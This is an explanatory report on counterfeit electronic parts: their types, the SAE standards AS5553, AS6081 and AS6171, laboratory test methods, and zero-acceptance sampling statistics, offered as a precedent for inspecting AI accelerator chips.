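# Sampling inspection of electronic parts for counterfeits as a precedent for AI chip inspection

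## What is a counterfeit electronic part, and why do defense buyers test samples?

A counterfeit electronic part is a chip or other component whose seller misrepresents its identity, origin, age or condition. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, used nearly the same definition (misrepresented identity or pedigree) in *DOD Supply Chain* (2012). For that report, its investigators bought military-grade parts on internet platforms to check their authenticity. Aerospace and defense companies encounter counterfeits mainly when they need a chip that its maker no longer sells and must buy it from a dealer who cannot show where it came from. Over about fifteen years, these companies, their distributors and their laboratories have settled on a routine in which a laboratory looks over the shipment, draws a sample, and examines it by X-ray, chemical analysis and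 electrical measurement. The laboratory also opens some of the component packages.

An accelerator, such as a data-center GPU, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. An inspector checking a batch of accelerators for copies, altered chips or swapped firmware would face a task similar to a defense buyer's. There would be many sealed packages, too valuable to open one by one, and the inspector couldn't rely on the owner's or seller's assurances. What can the inspector learn from how defense buyers test samples, and where does the comparison fail?

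The die is the piece of silicon inside a chip's package that carries the circuit. Firmware is low-level software, stored on a device, that starts and controls its hardware. Dealers sell parts in lots, which are groups offered together as the same product, usually with one date or lot code. When tests indicate that a part is counterfeit, the trade calls it a suspect counterfeit until the maker or an authority confirms the finding.

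### Seven types of counterfeit

AS6171, from the engineering standards body SAE International, is the main standard for laboratories that test suspect parts. Michael Azarian, a materials scientist at the University of Maryland, chairs the committee behind it. Azarian (2022), in *SAE AS6171*, lists seven types of counterfeit: recycled, remarked, overproduced, out-of-specification or defective, cloned, tampered, and parts with forged documentation.

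Recycled parts are used chips stripped from discarded equipment and sold as new. Thomas Sharpe, whose company SMT Corporation tests and resells obsolete components to defense firms, visited Shantou in southern China in 2008. In his Senate testimony, *Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the U.S. Military Supply Chain* (2011), he described used components that had been washed in the river and left to dry on its bank, sacks of harvested chips on the sidewalks, and finished counterfeits on sale inside the processing facility. He said people there regarded the business as a "green initiative" for reusing scrap.

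To make a remarked part, a counterfeiter removes the original part number or date code and prints a false one, so that an old or low-grade chip passes for a newer or better one. *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year* (2026), by Diganta Das, who chairs a long-running symposium on counterfeit parts at the same university, shows an example with a smeared maker's logo. Better remarking is harder to spot. Inspectors used to rub a suspect surface with acetone to see whether a fresh coating came off. In August 2009, Sharpe's company reported a coating that acetone does not affect, and in June 2011 it reported a way to remove markings that needs no new coating.

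Out-of-specification parts failed the maker's own checks, or would have, but reached the market anyway. Das shows X-rays of a genuine AD826 amplifier chip beside a counterfeit sold under that number. The counterfeit seems to have been an assembly reject from another chip company, Elantec. Overproduced parts are made on an authorized production line, but in larger numbers than authorized. For instance, a contract factory with an order for 10,000 chips might make 12,000 and sell the surplus itself. These chips can be physically identical to the legitimate product, which makes them hard to detect in a laboratory.

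A cloned part is an unauthorized copy of another maker's design. Das's closest example is a chip from an unauthorized distributor. Its date code matched no authentic product, and its copyright date did not match the 1975 date on Intel's part. Rochester, a company that supplies discontinued chips, identified it as illegally manufactured.

A tampered part is one that someone has deliberately altered to do something hidden or behave differently than expected. According to Azarian, it might carry out sabotage when triggered, age faster, or transmit signals without authorization. For example, a network chip might start leaking data when it receives a particular signal. The altered part could be otherwise authentic or a clone, and Azarian says that making an effective tampered clone takes resources on the scale of a state engaged in cyber-warfare.

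A genuine part can be sold with forged documents. A discussion in the trade magazine Aviation Maintenance (2026) gives the example of a component pulled from a scrapped aircraft and sold with false papers. Because the part is real, inspection and even material analysis may find nothing wrong with it, yet it is unfit for service.

Physical tests therefore work best on recycled, remarked and reject parts, which usually retain some trace of the chip's earlier life. These are also the types that counterfeiters produce for quick profit. An inspector of AI chips would probably worry more about clones and tampering, which parts laboratories have less practice detecting.

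### Old parts and the open market

Aircraft and weapons stay in service far longer than most chips stay in production. Once the maker stops producing a chip and its authorized distributors have sold their stock, a contractor repairing an old radar or flight computer can redesign the circuit board or look for leftover chips among independent distributors and brokers on the open market. Redesign costs money, and Sharpe asked Congress to fund it because it would reduce the need for open-market buying. Shortages also push buyers to the open market for parts still in production, as Azarian (2022) notes in the outline of a course on the standard.

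Counterfeits were available to meet this demand. While touring the component market in Shenzhen, Sharpe heard that 30 to 40 percent of what brokers sold there was counterfeit, and that some local buyers knowingly bought counterfeits at a 70 percent discount, accepting that up to 15 percent might not work at all. He also heard that sellers passed counterfeits off to brokers outside China as new, original factory parts. All of this is market hearsay, so the figures are not reliable.

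### The Senate inquiry and the procurement rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee opened an inquiry in March 2011, according to ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect parts. AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012) reported that committee staff examined defense supply-chain transactions from 2009 and 2010. In the press release for its final report, the committee (2012) counted about 1,800 cases of suspect counterfeits, involving more than a million parts and over 650 suppliers. Staff followed well over 100 of the cases back through the supply chain and traced more than 70 percent of the suspect parts in them to China. The United Kingdom and Canada came next, in some instances as resale points for Chinese parts.

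A defense buyer may not know where its parts came from. The suspect parts in a filter for the Navy's SH-60B helicopter started with a company in Shenzhen and changed hands five times before a Raytheon subcontractor bought them. Neither Raytheon nor the Department of Defense knew the parts came from that company until the committee's staff found out. In another case, the Missile Defense Agency told the committee that if suspect devices in the mission computer of its THAAD interceptor had failed, the missile would probably have failed too.

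The committee also looked at what companies did after finding a counterfeit. The Pentagon runs a database, the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), where agencies and contractors can file reports so that others avoid the same supplier. GIDEP received 271 reports in 2009 and 2010. That number can't be compared directly with the committee's 1,800 cases, because a report and a case are different units, but the committee concluded that the vast majority of its cases had not been reported to the Pentagon or to criminal authorities. Estimates of how common counterfeits were that rely on GIDEP filings from those years will therefore be too low.

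Congress acted before the final report came out. After a November 2011 hearing, Senators Levin and McCain attached an amendment to the defense authorization act for fiscal 2012, which President Obama signed on December 31, 2011. The department then implemented the resulting section 818 through two contract clauses in its procurement rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). One clause, 252.246-7007, requires contractors to run a system for detecting and avoiding counterfeit electronic parts. Contracting officers leave this clause out of contracts reserved for small businesses.

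The other clause, 252.246-7008, *Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023), covers whom the contractor buys from. It gives preference to the original manufacturer and authorized suppliers, meaning firms that have a contract with the manufacturer or its written permission to sell the part. If they cannot supply the part, the contractor may itself approve other suppliers, subject to review and audit by the Department of Defense. Contractors must include the clause in their subcontracts, except those with the original manufacturer. Under the DFARS, the clause applies to electronic parts and assemblies that contain them, including commercial products, so on that wording it would also apply to a defense purchase of servers containing AI accelerators.

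Since February 1, 2026, contracting officers have used a rewritten DFARS Part 246, pending permanent changes. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued the rewrite as a *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*.

### Which standard applies to whom

The Senate investigators found that companies tested parts in very different ways. Some applied aggressive solvents to the markings and opened packages to look at the die, while others accepted parts after a basic functional test. SAE International has tried to make testing uniform by publishing a separate standard for each kind of company in the supply chain.

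| Standard | Who uses it | Latest known edition |
|---|---|---|
| AS5553 | Companies that buy parts and build them into equipment, including repair organizations | E, November 2025 |
| AS6081 | Independent distributors and brokers | A, April 2023 |
| AS6496 | Authorized distributors | A, December 2024 |
| AS6171 | Test laboratories, independent or in-house | A, 2018 |

These SAE standards are voluntary, but they bind a company when a customer writes them into a contract, and each buyer can pass the requirement down to its own suppliers. SAE International's *AS5553E Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (2025) is at the top of that chain and bases the amount of precaution on how critical the equipment is. SAE International's *AS6081A* (2023) covers how independent distributors find reliable sources, assess risk, and control and report suspect parts. SAE International's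 *AS6496A* (2024) sets requirements for authorized distributors, but almost none of them apply when the distributor acts as a broker or independent seller in the transaction.

SAE International's *Compliance Verification Criterion Standard for AS6081A* (2024) is the checklist that auditors use to certify independent distributors. A distributor must keep its traceability and test records for at least ten years. It must lock suspect parts behind physical barriers, never release them for use as they are, and eventually destroy them or hand them to the authorities. It must also warn its own management and any customer who may have received the same part number from the same supplier in the past ten years. If no law or contract names a reporting agency, the distributor must report to a national body and to at least one of GIDEP, ERAI and the UK Anti-Counterfeiting Forum. Even if the standard is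 voluntary, these rules address the lack of reporting that the Senate committee criticized.

AS6171 matters most for the comparison with AI chips because it governs the tests. SAE first published it in October 2016 as a general document on risk, sampling and reporting, with a set of "slash sheets" on individual test methods. Outside accreditors must approve a laboratory before it can test to the standard. A revision has been in preparation for years. In April 2026 Das listed the 2018 edition as the one in use, with a "full scale update in progress" and several finished slash sheets waiting for a coordinated release. CALCE's *Counterfeit Symposium 2026* (2026), the program for the June event, lists Azarian as presenting the revision and an online tool for choosing tests. The University of Maryland's *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* (2026) mentions a course on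 the impact of the "2026 updates". Neither page gives a publication date for the revision, so the 2018 edition is the latest SAE is known to have issued.

The revision would make the standard more applicable to AI chips. Azarian noted in 2022 that the edition then in force did not address tampered parts, and in *An Update on the SAE AS6171 Standards* he lists tampered parts and assemblies as additions to its scope. Assemblies are relevant because data-center accelerators usually arrive mounted on a board or module with memory and other chips. Das gives an example of a counterfeit assembly, a network card photographed next to a known-good one.

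### Why test at all, and why only a sample

SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) treats testing as a fallback. Its requirements apply once a buyer has decided to use parts with no documented path back to the maker, has bought from a broker or independent distributor, or has some other specific reason for concern. They do not cover parts that come straight from an authorized supplier with intact records. SAE's reason is that "No amount of testing can confirm an item as authentic." Only an unbroken chain of custody can do that. A test can find evidence that a part is counterfeit, but passing shows only that the laboratory did not find the defects it looked for.

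This result is discouraging for anyone hoping that a laboratory could certify an AI chip as genuine. But most of today's accelerators are current products of companies still in business, so an inspector could ask the maker for records or reference samples, which the buyer of a long-discontinued chip may be unable to get.

Laboratories test a sample because testing every part would cost too much and because some of the most informative tests ruin the part. Decapsulation, for example, opens the package, usually with acid, so that the laboratory can look at the die, and the part can't be installed afterward. Under AS6171, the laboratory gives every part in the lot a general visual inspection, then draws parts at random for the other tests. The number drawn depends on the size of the lot and the level of risk. Generalizing from the sample to the lot assumes that the parts share a history, which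 is why the distributors' standard refers throughout to "homogeneous" lots. If a dealer has mixed a few hundred recycled chips into a batch of genuine ones, a small sample may miss them.

The inference also fails if the seller controls the sample. The Senate committee described how L-3 Communications, a defense contractor, bought counterfeit memory chips from a supplier in China. The supplier chose 18 parts and sent them to L-3's US distributor for testing. They passed as authentic, and the supplier then sold L-3 more than ten thousand chips, which L-3's process at the time allowed it to accept without further independent tests.

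Random selection by the laboratory prevents that, but a dealer can still remove the worst-looking parts from a doubtful lot before the laboratory draws its sample. The remaining parts have the same unknown origin as the removed ones, and the laboratory no longer has the evidence that would have made it suspicious. AS6081A forbids distributors to remove parts this way and requires them to put the same prohibition in their contracts with suppliers.

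## What does each test examine, and which tests destroy the part?

A laboratory begins with the tests that are cheapest, easiest and most likely to find a suspect part, and leaves the expensive and destructive ones for later. PJLA's *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for assessors who accredit laboratories to AS6171, gives this as the principle behind the standard's test sequence. The order saves money when a lot is bad, because the laboratory halts once a test finds a suspect part and notifies the customer, who can reject the lot or pay for more testing.

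Different counterfeits fail at different points in the test sequence, so it helps to follow one hypothetical chip through it. Suppose a dealer pulls a working commercial-grade chip off a scrapped circuit board and wants to sell it as the military-grade version, which the maker has tested more thoroughly. He straightens the pins and coats them with fresh solder. Then he sands the old part number off the top, covers the scratches with a black coating, and laser-marks the new number and a recent date code. Hewett describes all of these tricks in *Methods Used in the Detection of Counterfeit Electronic Components*, drawing on his work at a testing company in Florida.

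### Documents, packaging and the outside of the part

Hewett first records the condition of the unopened box. Chips wrapped in old newspaper are a warning sign. If the packaging looks like the manufacturer's own, he scans the barcodes and compares them with the printed label. Curtiss-Wright, a defense electronics company, lists other warning signs in *Verification of Authenticity* (2020), its procedure for parts bought from independent distributors: misspelled documents, missing logos, and date codes that conflict with the manufacturer's end-of-production notice. Under AS6171, the laboratory must also look up earlier problem reports on the same type of part.

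These checks don't damage the parts, and they catch careless sellers but miss good forgeries. The example chip would fail only if the dealer had made a mistake, such as choosing a date code from after the maker discontinued the product.

Next, an inspector looks over the whole lot with the naked eye. The parts should have the same codes, look alike, and appear to have had the same handling and storage. The inspector then examines a sample under magnification. Curtiss-Wright requires at least 20x, while Hewett wants at least 50x and recommends a lens that can reach 200x.

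Plastic packages come out of a mold, so the top and bottom should have the same even grain. Sanding removes the grain, and a coating replaces it with a different one. The mold also leaves small marks that are normally smooth, and Hewett treats a grainy one as a sign of resurfacing. A counterfeiter's laser may burn the plastic where a stroke starts, stops or changes direction, and two copies of the same letter on one chip may not match. The tips of the pins should be bare copper where the maker cut them. If solder covers the tips, someone has probably recoated the pins to make a used part look new. Many larger chips connect through a grid of solder balls on the underside instead of pins. A scratch that continues under a ball suggests that someone removed the original balls and attached new ones.

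Curtiss-Wright expects visual inspection, if done properly, to catch many counterfeits because so many are recycled parts with reworked pins and markings. But scratches on a pin may come from the maker's own tooling or test socket rather than from earlier use in a circuit board, and factory testing leaves dents in the solder balls of some genuine chips. Inspectors will also find nothing wrong with the surface of a factory reject or an overproduced chip, because nobody has altered it.

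The inspector also measures the sampled parts and compares them with the datasheet, the maker's published specification. Thickness matters most because sanding makes the package thinner. A light sanding followed by a thick coating could still leave the part within the datasheet's tolerances.

### Solvents and scraping

In the next group of tests, the laboratory tries to remove whatever a counterfeiter has added. To check the markings, it applies a mixture of three parts mineral spirits to one part alcohol, which can dissolve poorly cured ink. Hewett considers this unreliable for finding counterfeits because most false markings withstand it. Curtiss-Wright exempts laser-marked parts, which solvents do not affect.

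Acetone is better at finding a false coating. The inspector wipes the top of the package and looks for black material on the swab, a change in texture, sanding scratches, or the old part number showing through. Counterfeiters responded with coatings that acetone does not dissolve, like the one Sharpe's company reported in 2009. Laboratories therefore added a heated commercial solvent. Curtiss-Wright's procedure uses Dynasolve 750 at 105 °C for 45 minutes.

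The scrape test can find some coatings that solvents miss. The inspector holds a sharp blade upright and draws it lightly across the surface. An original surface usually shows a scar, while a coated one flakes and may reveal the earlier markings. ACT's *AS6171 Comparison to AS6081*, a 2017 white paper from a New York laboratory that sells these tests, describes a clear coating that resists all the solvents in the AS6171 sequence but may flake under a blade. Hewett prefers scraping to hot solvents because the solvents are dangerous and work reliably only at the right temperature and for the right time.

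These tests would probably expose the example chip. An older coating would turn the swab black, and a newer one would flake under the blade. The laboratory still has to rule out innocent explanations, because acetone can strip genuine ink and chip makers occasionally remark their own products after retesting them for a different speed or temperature grade. Hewett says that makers do this rarely and neatly, and that only the maker can settle the question. On metal-lidded packages, solvents remove almost any marking and scraping has no effect, so Curtiss-Wright exempts them from both the resurfacing solvents and the blade.

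The circuit inside a part survives the scrape test, which Hewett calls nondestructive. But few buyers would want to install a part with a scarred or dissolved surface, so laboratories use only a few parts for the scrape and solvent tests. In Curtiss-Wright's template report on a lot of 100 IBM processors, the laboratory puts three parts through each solvent test, scrapes three, and opens the packages of three, but lists only three parts as destroyed. That count would be consistent with using the same three parts for all of these tests.

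### Two kinds of X-ray test

Laboratories use X-rays in two different tests. X-ray fluorescence (XRF) identifies the chemical elements at a spot on the part and measures their proportions. The instrument fires X-rays at the spot, and the atoms there emit X-rays of their own at energies characteristic of each element. X-ray imaging records the X-rays that pass through the part, as in a hospital, and produces a picture of its internal structure.

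XRF is most useful on the finish of the pins, which the trade often calls "leads". European rules known as RoHS restrict the metal lead in electronics, and the markings on many chips show whether they comply. If a chip marked as lead-free has tin-lead solder on its pins, someone has probably altered it. A lead-free finish on a chip that should have tin-lead is also suspicious. The example chip would fail this test only if the dealer had used solder that didn't match the original finish.

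Curtiss-Wright treats XRF as a supplement to visual inspection. The inspector chooses parts for XRF to include one of each variation seen under magnification, rather than drawing them at random. The company rules out portable XRF instruments as too inaccurate, so the parts must go to an enclosed benchtop machine.

AS6171 adds an X-ray fluorescence (XRF) scan of the package body, which the laboratory can compare with a known-good sample or the maker's declaration of materials. Most chips contain traces of gold or silver. Hewett once opened a part in which XRF had detected neither and found no die inside. XRF leaves the part intact but does not reveal the circuit layout, so a clone made from ordinary materials could pass.

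X-ray imaging shows the size of the die, the metal frame that holds it, and the thickness and routing of the bond wires that connect the die to the pins. If these differ between parts with the same date code, the lot is probably a mixture. The images can also reveal a missing die or broken wires, and an unusual number of voids in the solder balls may mean someone has replaced the balls. Hewett adds that the laboratory can image parts without taking them out of their packaging.

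The example chip would pass, because the commercial and military versions often have the same die. A tampered part could pass as well, because an image of a die's outline does not show whether someone has altered its circuitry. Curtiss-Wright considers imaging nondestructive as long as the dose stays below the chip maker's limit. Parts exposed beyond that limit can't go back into the lot, though the laboratory may use them for destructive tests.

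### Acoustic and electron microscopy

Two other methods can catch well-made resurfacing, although neither is part of AS6171's default sequence. An acoustic microscope sends ultrasound into the package and maps the echoes. It is mainly used to find delamination, the separation of layers inside the package. Rough removal from a circuit board can cause delamination, but so can bad storage, so delamination alone doesn't prove that a part is used. According to Hewett, the microscope can also detect earlier markings on a remarked part. If so, it would show the example chip's commercial part number beneath the coating without destroying the chip.

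A scanning electron microscope shows the surface in much finer detail than an optical one. Curtiss-Wright asks for an image of the top surface at about 5,000 times magnification, to compare with the untouched surface of an authentic part. The inspector looks for signs of microblasting, in which a counterfeiter removes the markings with a jet of fine abrasive. Some of the grit sticks in soft plastic, and the laboratory can identify the chemical elements in the grit. The method is less conclusive on ceramic and metal packages, which are harder. Curtiss-Wright classes the test as destructive and requires it on only one part.

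AS6171 also includes three methods for analyzing materials, which Azarian lists as Raman spectroscopy, infrared spectroscopy and thermogravimetric analysis (measuring how a sample's weight changes as it heats up). These methods may help when a laboratory suspects that a coating or package plastic is wrong but can't tell from its appearance.

### Opening the package

Decapsulation opens the package to expose the die, which destroys the part. The laboratory dissolves the resin of a plastic package with heated sulfuric or fuming nitric acid, which does not damage the die. It pries or cuts the lid off a ceramic package and saws open a metal can. The inspector then examines the die under a microscope for the maker's name or logo, a part number, a copyright date, and the mask number that identifies the chip design.

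The test is good at finding a chip that is something else entirely. It can also expose a recovered die, which counterfeiters sometimes move from one package to another (ERAI, 2019). Curtiss-Wright tells inspectors to look for doubled bond wires, damage and contamination that might reveal this. A clone may have the wrong copyright date or layout.

The example chip would also pass this test, because its die is genuine and comes from the right maker. Hewett points out that commercial and industrial versions usually share a die and that the maker decides the grade by testing the finished part. A mismatch does not always prove that a part is counterfeit. Makers license designs to one another and use the same die in several products, so a genuine part may contain a die with an unfamiliar name or number.

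Passive components, such as resistors and capacitors, have no die, and many have no markings for a solvent to remove. According to ACT, AS6171 requires the laboratory to examine the internal structure of these parts, including by cutting through them.

### Electrical tests

Electrical tests check whether a part behaves as its datasheet specifies. The simplest are direct current (DC) tests, in which the laboratory applies steady voltages and checks the currents and voltages at the pins. More elaborate tests check how fast the part switches, and functional tests check whether it works as intended. SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Electrical Test Methods* (2016) covers several levels of testing, as well as burn-in, which runs a part under stress to provoke early failures, and tests that cycle the part between temperatures.

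AS6171's default sequence requires only DC tests at room temperature, about 25 °C. ACT argues that these are the best way to find factory rejects and recovered dies. A reject has the maker's genuine markings and an untouched surface, so a failed measurement may be the first sign of a problem. Ordinary DC measurements leave a part usable.

They would probably not catch the example chip, because it is a working product of the right type. Tests at the temperature limits of the military grade might catch it, but some commercial chips work well beyond their rated range. Hewett warns that a recycled part may pass even a full functional test and still fail early in service.

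Tampered parts are even harder to detect. Azarian notes that a hidden circuit is worth inserting only if it can pass the maker's usual tests, so typical functional testing and superficial structural inspection are not useful against it. The alteration may be as small as a thinner wire on the die or a change in the silicon's doping. The default sequence does not include design recovery, the AS6171 method in which a laboratory works out a chip's layout and function from the physical part.

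Under SAE International's *Test Methods Standard; General Requirements, Suspect/Counterfeit, Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Parts* (2018), if a chip has memory that keeps its contents without power, the laboratory checks, when the customer's order calls for it, whether that memory is programmed. The laboratory states in its report whether it ran this test. The standard's general requirements don't have the laboratory compare the contents, including any software, with an authentic copy.

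So the evidence against the example chip comes from its surface and perhaps its pins, while the more expensive internal tests would support the dealer's story. A factory reject, by contrast, would pass the surface tests and fail the electrical ones. PJLA's checklist lets the laboratory reach a verdict on a single conclusive indicator, such as a missing die or a completely different one. Several weak indicators may not be enough. The laboratory calls a part suspect when the evidence makes counterfeiting more likely than not, and it must try to distinguish counterfeiting from ordinary poor quality. If flakes came off the example chip and the old part number appeared underneath, the laboratory would hardly need more evidence, though it should still ask the maker whether the maker had remarked the part.

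### What the laboratory compares the part with

Almost every test depends on knowing what a genuine part looks like. Hewett prefers to compare against a known-good sample, a new and authentic part with the same part number. The sample shows details that a datasheet leaves out, such as the grain of the plastic, the style of the logo or the layout of the die. Curtiss-Wright wants the reference part to come from the maker or an authorized distributor and, for X-ray imaging and electron microscopy, to have the same or a nearby date code. Makers move production between factories and change their markings and dies, so a genuine part could look wrong next to a genuine one made ten years earlier.

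Without a reference sample, the laboratory can measure the part against the limits on the datasheet or drawing. It can also ask the maker for help, as Curtiss-Wright recommends for discrepancies in die markings, though not every maker will help. If the laboratory has neither a reference sample nor published limits, it checks whether the parts in the lot are consistent with one another. AS6171 requires the laboratory to report which of these methods it used.

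Comparing the parts in a lot with each other can reveal a mixture, but a lot made up entirely of the same clone would look consistent. Datasheet limits can be used to check dimensions and voltages but give little information about texture or the die. Curtiss-Wright says its methods may not definitively distinguish authentic parts from counterfeits without an authentic example or help from the maker.

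### How AS6081 and AS6171 differ

AS6171 has a different test sequence for each risk tier. If the customer does not specify a tier, the laboratory must run at least the moderate-risk sequence for complex active parts, a category that includes most integrated circuits. In 2017, ACT compared that tier's tests with those in the original 2012 edition of AS6081, the distributors' standard. The table combines ACT's comparison with Azarian's list of the default tests and Curtiss-Wright's references to AS6081.

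| Test | AS6081 (2012 edition) | AS6171 default | Effect on the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, packaging, visual inspection | Yes | Yes | None |
| Dimensions | Yes | Yes | None |
| Light acetone wipe | Yes | Yes | May remove ink |
| Hard acetone rub | No | Yes | May damage surface |
| Heated commercial solvent | One product | Choice of four products | May damage surface |
| Scrape test | No | Yes | Scars surface |
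| XRF of pins | Yes | Yes | None |
| XRF of package body | No | Yes | None |
| X-ray imaging | Yes | Yes | None within dose limit |
| Opening the package | Active parts | Active and passive parts | Destroys it |
| DC electrical test | Only if the customer asks | Yes | None |

ACT had a commercial reason to recommend the longer list, but the added tests address weaknesses in the shorter one. Scraping catches coatings that solvents miss, and electrical tests can catch rejects that look genuine. ACT also noted that AS6171 requires laboratories to have ISO 17025 accreditation, which covers technical competence, whereas AS6081 required only a certified quality-management system.

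The 2023 revision, AS6081A, has closed part of this gap. According to SMT Corporation's *AS6081 Fraudulent/Counterfeit Electronic Parts*, a trade listing, the revision no longer has its own test methods and refers to AS6171 instead. A distributor that performs a scrape test under AS6081A should therefore follow the same method as an AS6171 laboratory.

But the revision does not require the distributor to perform one. SAE International's audit checklist requires distributors to verify parts according to the customer's requirements and their own quality system. They must tell the customer which tests they have done or will do on each lot, even if there are none. The checklist sets no minimum, so a buyer who orders AS6081A parts without specifying tests could get less testing than the 2012 edition prescribed. This affects military purchases because, as ANSI's *What Is AS6081?* reports, the US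 Defense Logistics Agency requires independent distributors of electronic components to follow the standard. A2 Global, a parts distributor with its own laboratories, advertises two levels of AS6081 testing and includes electrical tests in one of them.

A buyer therefore has to name the tests it wants. Curtiss-Wright did this under the older edition. Its list went beyond ACT's summary of AS6081 in some respects, adding a scrape test, an electron microscope image and a check that the pins will take solder. It did not include electrical testing, which customers had to order separately.

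## How many parts do the standards test, and what does a clean sample show?

After choosing the tests, a buyer must decide how many parts to put through each one. The standards provide sampling plans for this, and a simple probability calculation shows how likely a given plan is to detect counterfeits.

### Zero-acceptance sampling

AS6171 uses zero-acceptance sampling, in which one bad part in the sample fails the whole lot. According to PJLA's checklist, the standard takes its sample sizes from an appendix to MIL-PRF-38535, the US military's general specification for manufacturing integrated circuits. One table covers lots of more than 200 parts and another covers smaller lots, but the checklist doesn't reproduce the numbers.

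Testing stops if the sample contains a suspect part. A customer that wants to continue should decide whether to enlarge the sample or test every part.

*MILPRF50884F*, a US military specification for printed wiring boards, includes a public example of a zero-acceptance table. The table has several series, and the specification assigns one to each inspection. Under the series with the largest samples, an inspector tests 50 boards from a lot of 51 to 500, 75 from a lot of up to 1,200, and 116 from a lot of up to 3,200. The series with the smallest samples requires one to four boards. A lot that fails can be reinspected, but the inspector must double the sample or test every board, again with no failures allowed. These numbers aren't from AS6171, but they show the usual pattern, in which the sample grows much more slowly than the lot.

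PJLA's checklist contradicts some web pages that say AS6171 uses tables based on an acceptable quality level (AQL). The standards body ASTM (2009) defines the AQL as a percentage of defective items at which a sampling plan will accept lots most of the time. AQL plans suit a steady series of lots from a stable process, such as the screws a factory might buy every week. The difference matters to a buyer because AQL plans mainly protect the producer from having acceptable lots rejected.

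A buyer of discontinued chips usually has one lot from an unknown source, and a single fake in it may be dangerous. *Sampling Plans with Low Consumers' Risk* (1990) lists isolated lots and severe defects as cases for different plans, which start from the buyer's risk of accepting a bad lot. Unlike an ordinary defect, a counterfeit is also evidence about the seller, so one chip with a false part number gives the buyer good reason to distrust the rest of the lot.

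Accepting a lot under zero acceptance means only that the inspector found no bad parts in the sample. The lot may still contain some, although *MILPRF50884F* calls its table "zero defect" sampling.

### One company's numbers

Curtiss-Wright's procedure does give sample sizes. It cites AS6081, in the 2012 edition, for most of its test methods but gives no source for the sizes themselves. After an inspector has looked over the whole lot with the naked eye, the following samples apply to each date code with at least ten parts:

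| Test | Parts from each date code |
|---|---|
| Visual inspection under magnification | 122, or all if fewer |
| X-ray imaging | 45, or all if fewer |
| Measuring dimensions | 20, or all if fewer |
| Solvent tests, scrape test, XRF of pins, solderability | 3 for each test |
| Opening the package | 3 |
| Electron microscopy | 1 |

If a date code has nine parts or fewer, the inspector examines, measures and X-rays all of them but opens only one. The rule applies separately to each date code, so decapsulation would destroy fifteen chips in a shipment of 1,000 with five date codes, but three if all the chips shared one date code.

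### The chance of catching a bad part

Suppose that a share p of a very large lot is bad, that the laboratory draws n parts at random, and that the test never makes a mistake. The first part drawn is good with probability 1 − p. Removing one part hardly changes a very large lot, so the second part is also good with probability 1 − p, and so on. The probability that all n parts are good is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that the sample contains at least one bad part, which fails the lot, is:

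**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If 1 percent of the lot is bad, a sample of 122 comes up clean with probability 0.99¹²², or about 29 percent. The plan catches the lot the other 71 percent of the time. The same calculation for the other sample sizes gives the following results, assuming that each test is perfect:

| Parts tested | Chance of a catch if 1% are bad | If 5% are bad | If 10% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
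| 122 | 71% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 45 | 36% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 27% |

The formula uses the number of parts tested but not the size of the lot, so a sample of 122 gives about the same protection for a lot of 10,000 as for a lot of 100,000. Smaller shares of bad parts take larger samples to detect. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad part in a lot, the laboratory would need to test 299 parts if 1 percent are bad, and almost 3,000 if 0.1 percent are bad.

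By the same formula, a lot with 1 percent bad parts would pass about 66 percent of the time if the plan tolerated one bad part among the 122, compared with 29 percent under the zero-acceptance rule.

### What a clean sample rules out

A buyer with a clean report wants to know how many bad parts could still be in the lot. The usual way to answer is to ask how large the bad share would have to be for a clean sample to be a real surprise. With 95 percent confidence, "a real surprise" means a result that would happen no more than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

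**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

If a sample of 122 parts contains no counterfeits, the buyer can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 2.4 percent of the lot is counterfeit. This limit rises to 6.4 percent for a sample of 45 parts and 63 percent for a sample of three. So if three opened chips all contain the right die, the buyer can rule out, at the same confidence, only that more than 63 percent of the lot has the wrong one. For samples of about 30 or more, 3 divided by the sample size is a good approximation of the limit.

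This is not the same as a 95 percent probability that the bad share is below the limit. That probability also depends on what the buyer knew beforehand. A clean sample from a dealer with a long record of good deliveries should leave the buyer more confident than an identical sample from a new company.

Under AS6171, the laboratory concludes only that the parts passed the required tests and that there was "no evidence of counterfeiting based on the testing performed". It must also state how many parts went through each test and report every test it ran. A customer can therefore put the numbers into the formulas, and a laboratory can't repeat a test until a sample passes and report only the last result.

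### When the test itself can miss

Real tests miss some counterfeits. Sensitivity, written s, is the probability that a test flags a part that really is bad. A randomly drawn part is bad with probability p, and the test then flags it with probability s, so the chance that any one part fails is s × p. The formula becomes:

**1 − (1 − sp)ⁿ**

If 1 percent of a lot is bad and the test is perfect, the chance of finding at least one bad part is 71 percent with a sample of 122 and 36 percent with a sample of 45. If the test detects only 80 percent of bad parts, those chances fall to 62 and 30 percent. At 50 percent sensitivity, they fall to 46 and 20 percent. These sensitivities are only illustrations, but there is some evidence on how well laboratories actually do.

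Lower sensitivity also weakens the conclusion from a clean sample, because the upper limit on the bad share is divided by s. With 50 percent sensitivity, 122 clean parts rule out only bad shares above about 4.9 percent. Three clean parts at that sensitivity rule out nothing at the 95 percent level, because even if every part in the lot were counterfeit, all three would pass one time in eight.

This formula assumes that the test's errors are independent from part to part, but misses often have a common cause. If a counterfeiter has used a coating that resists the laboratory's solvents, the solvent test will miss every part with that coating, however many the laboratory tests. In that case it is more accurate to treat s as the chance that the test works at all against this type of counterfeit. The overall chance of catching at least one counterfeit is then s × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ], which can never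 exceed s.

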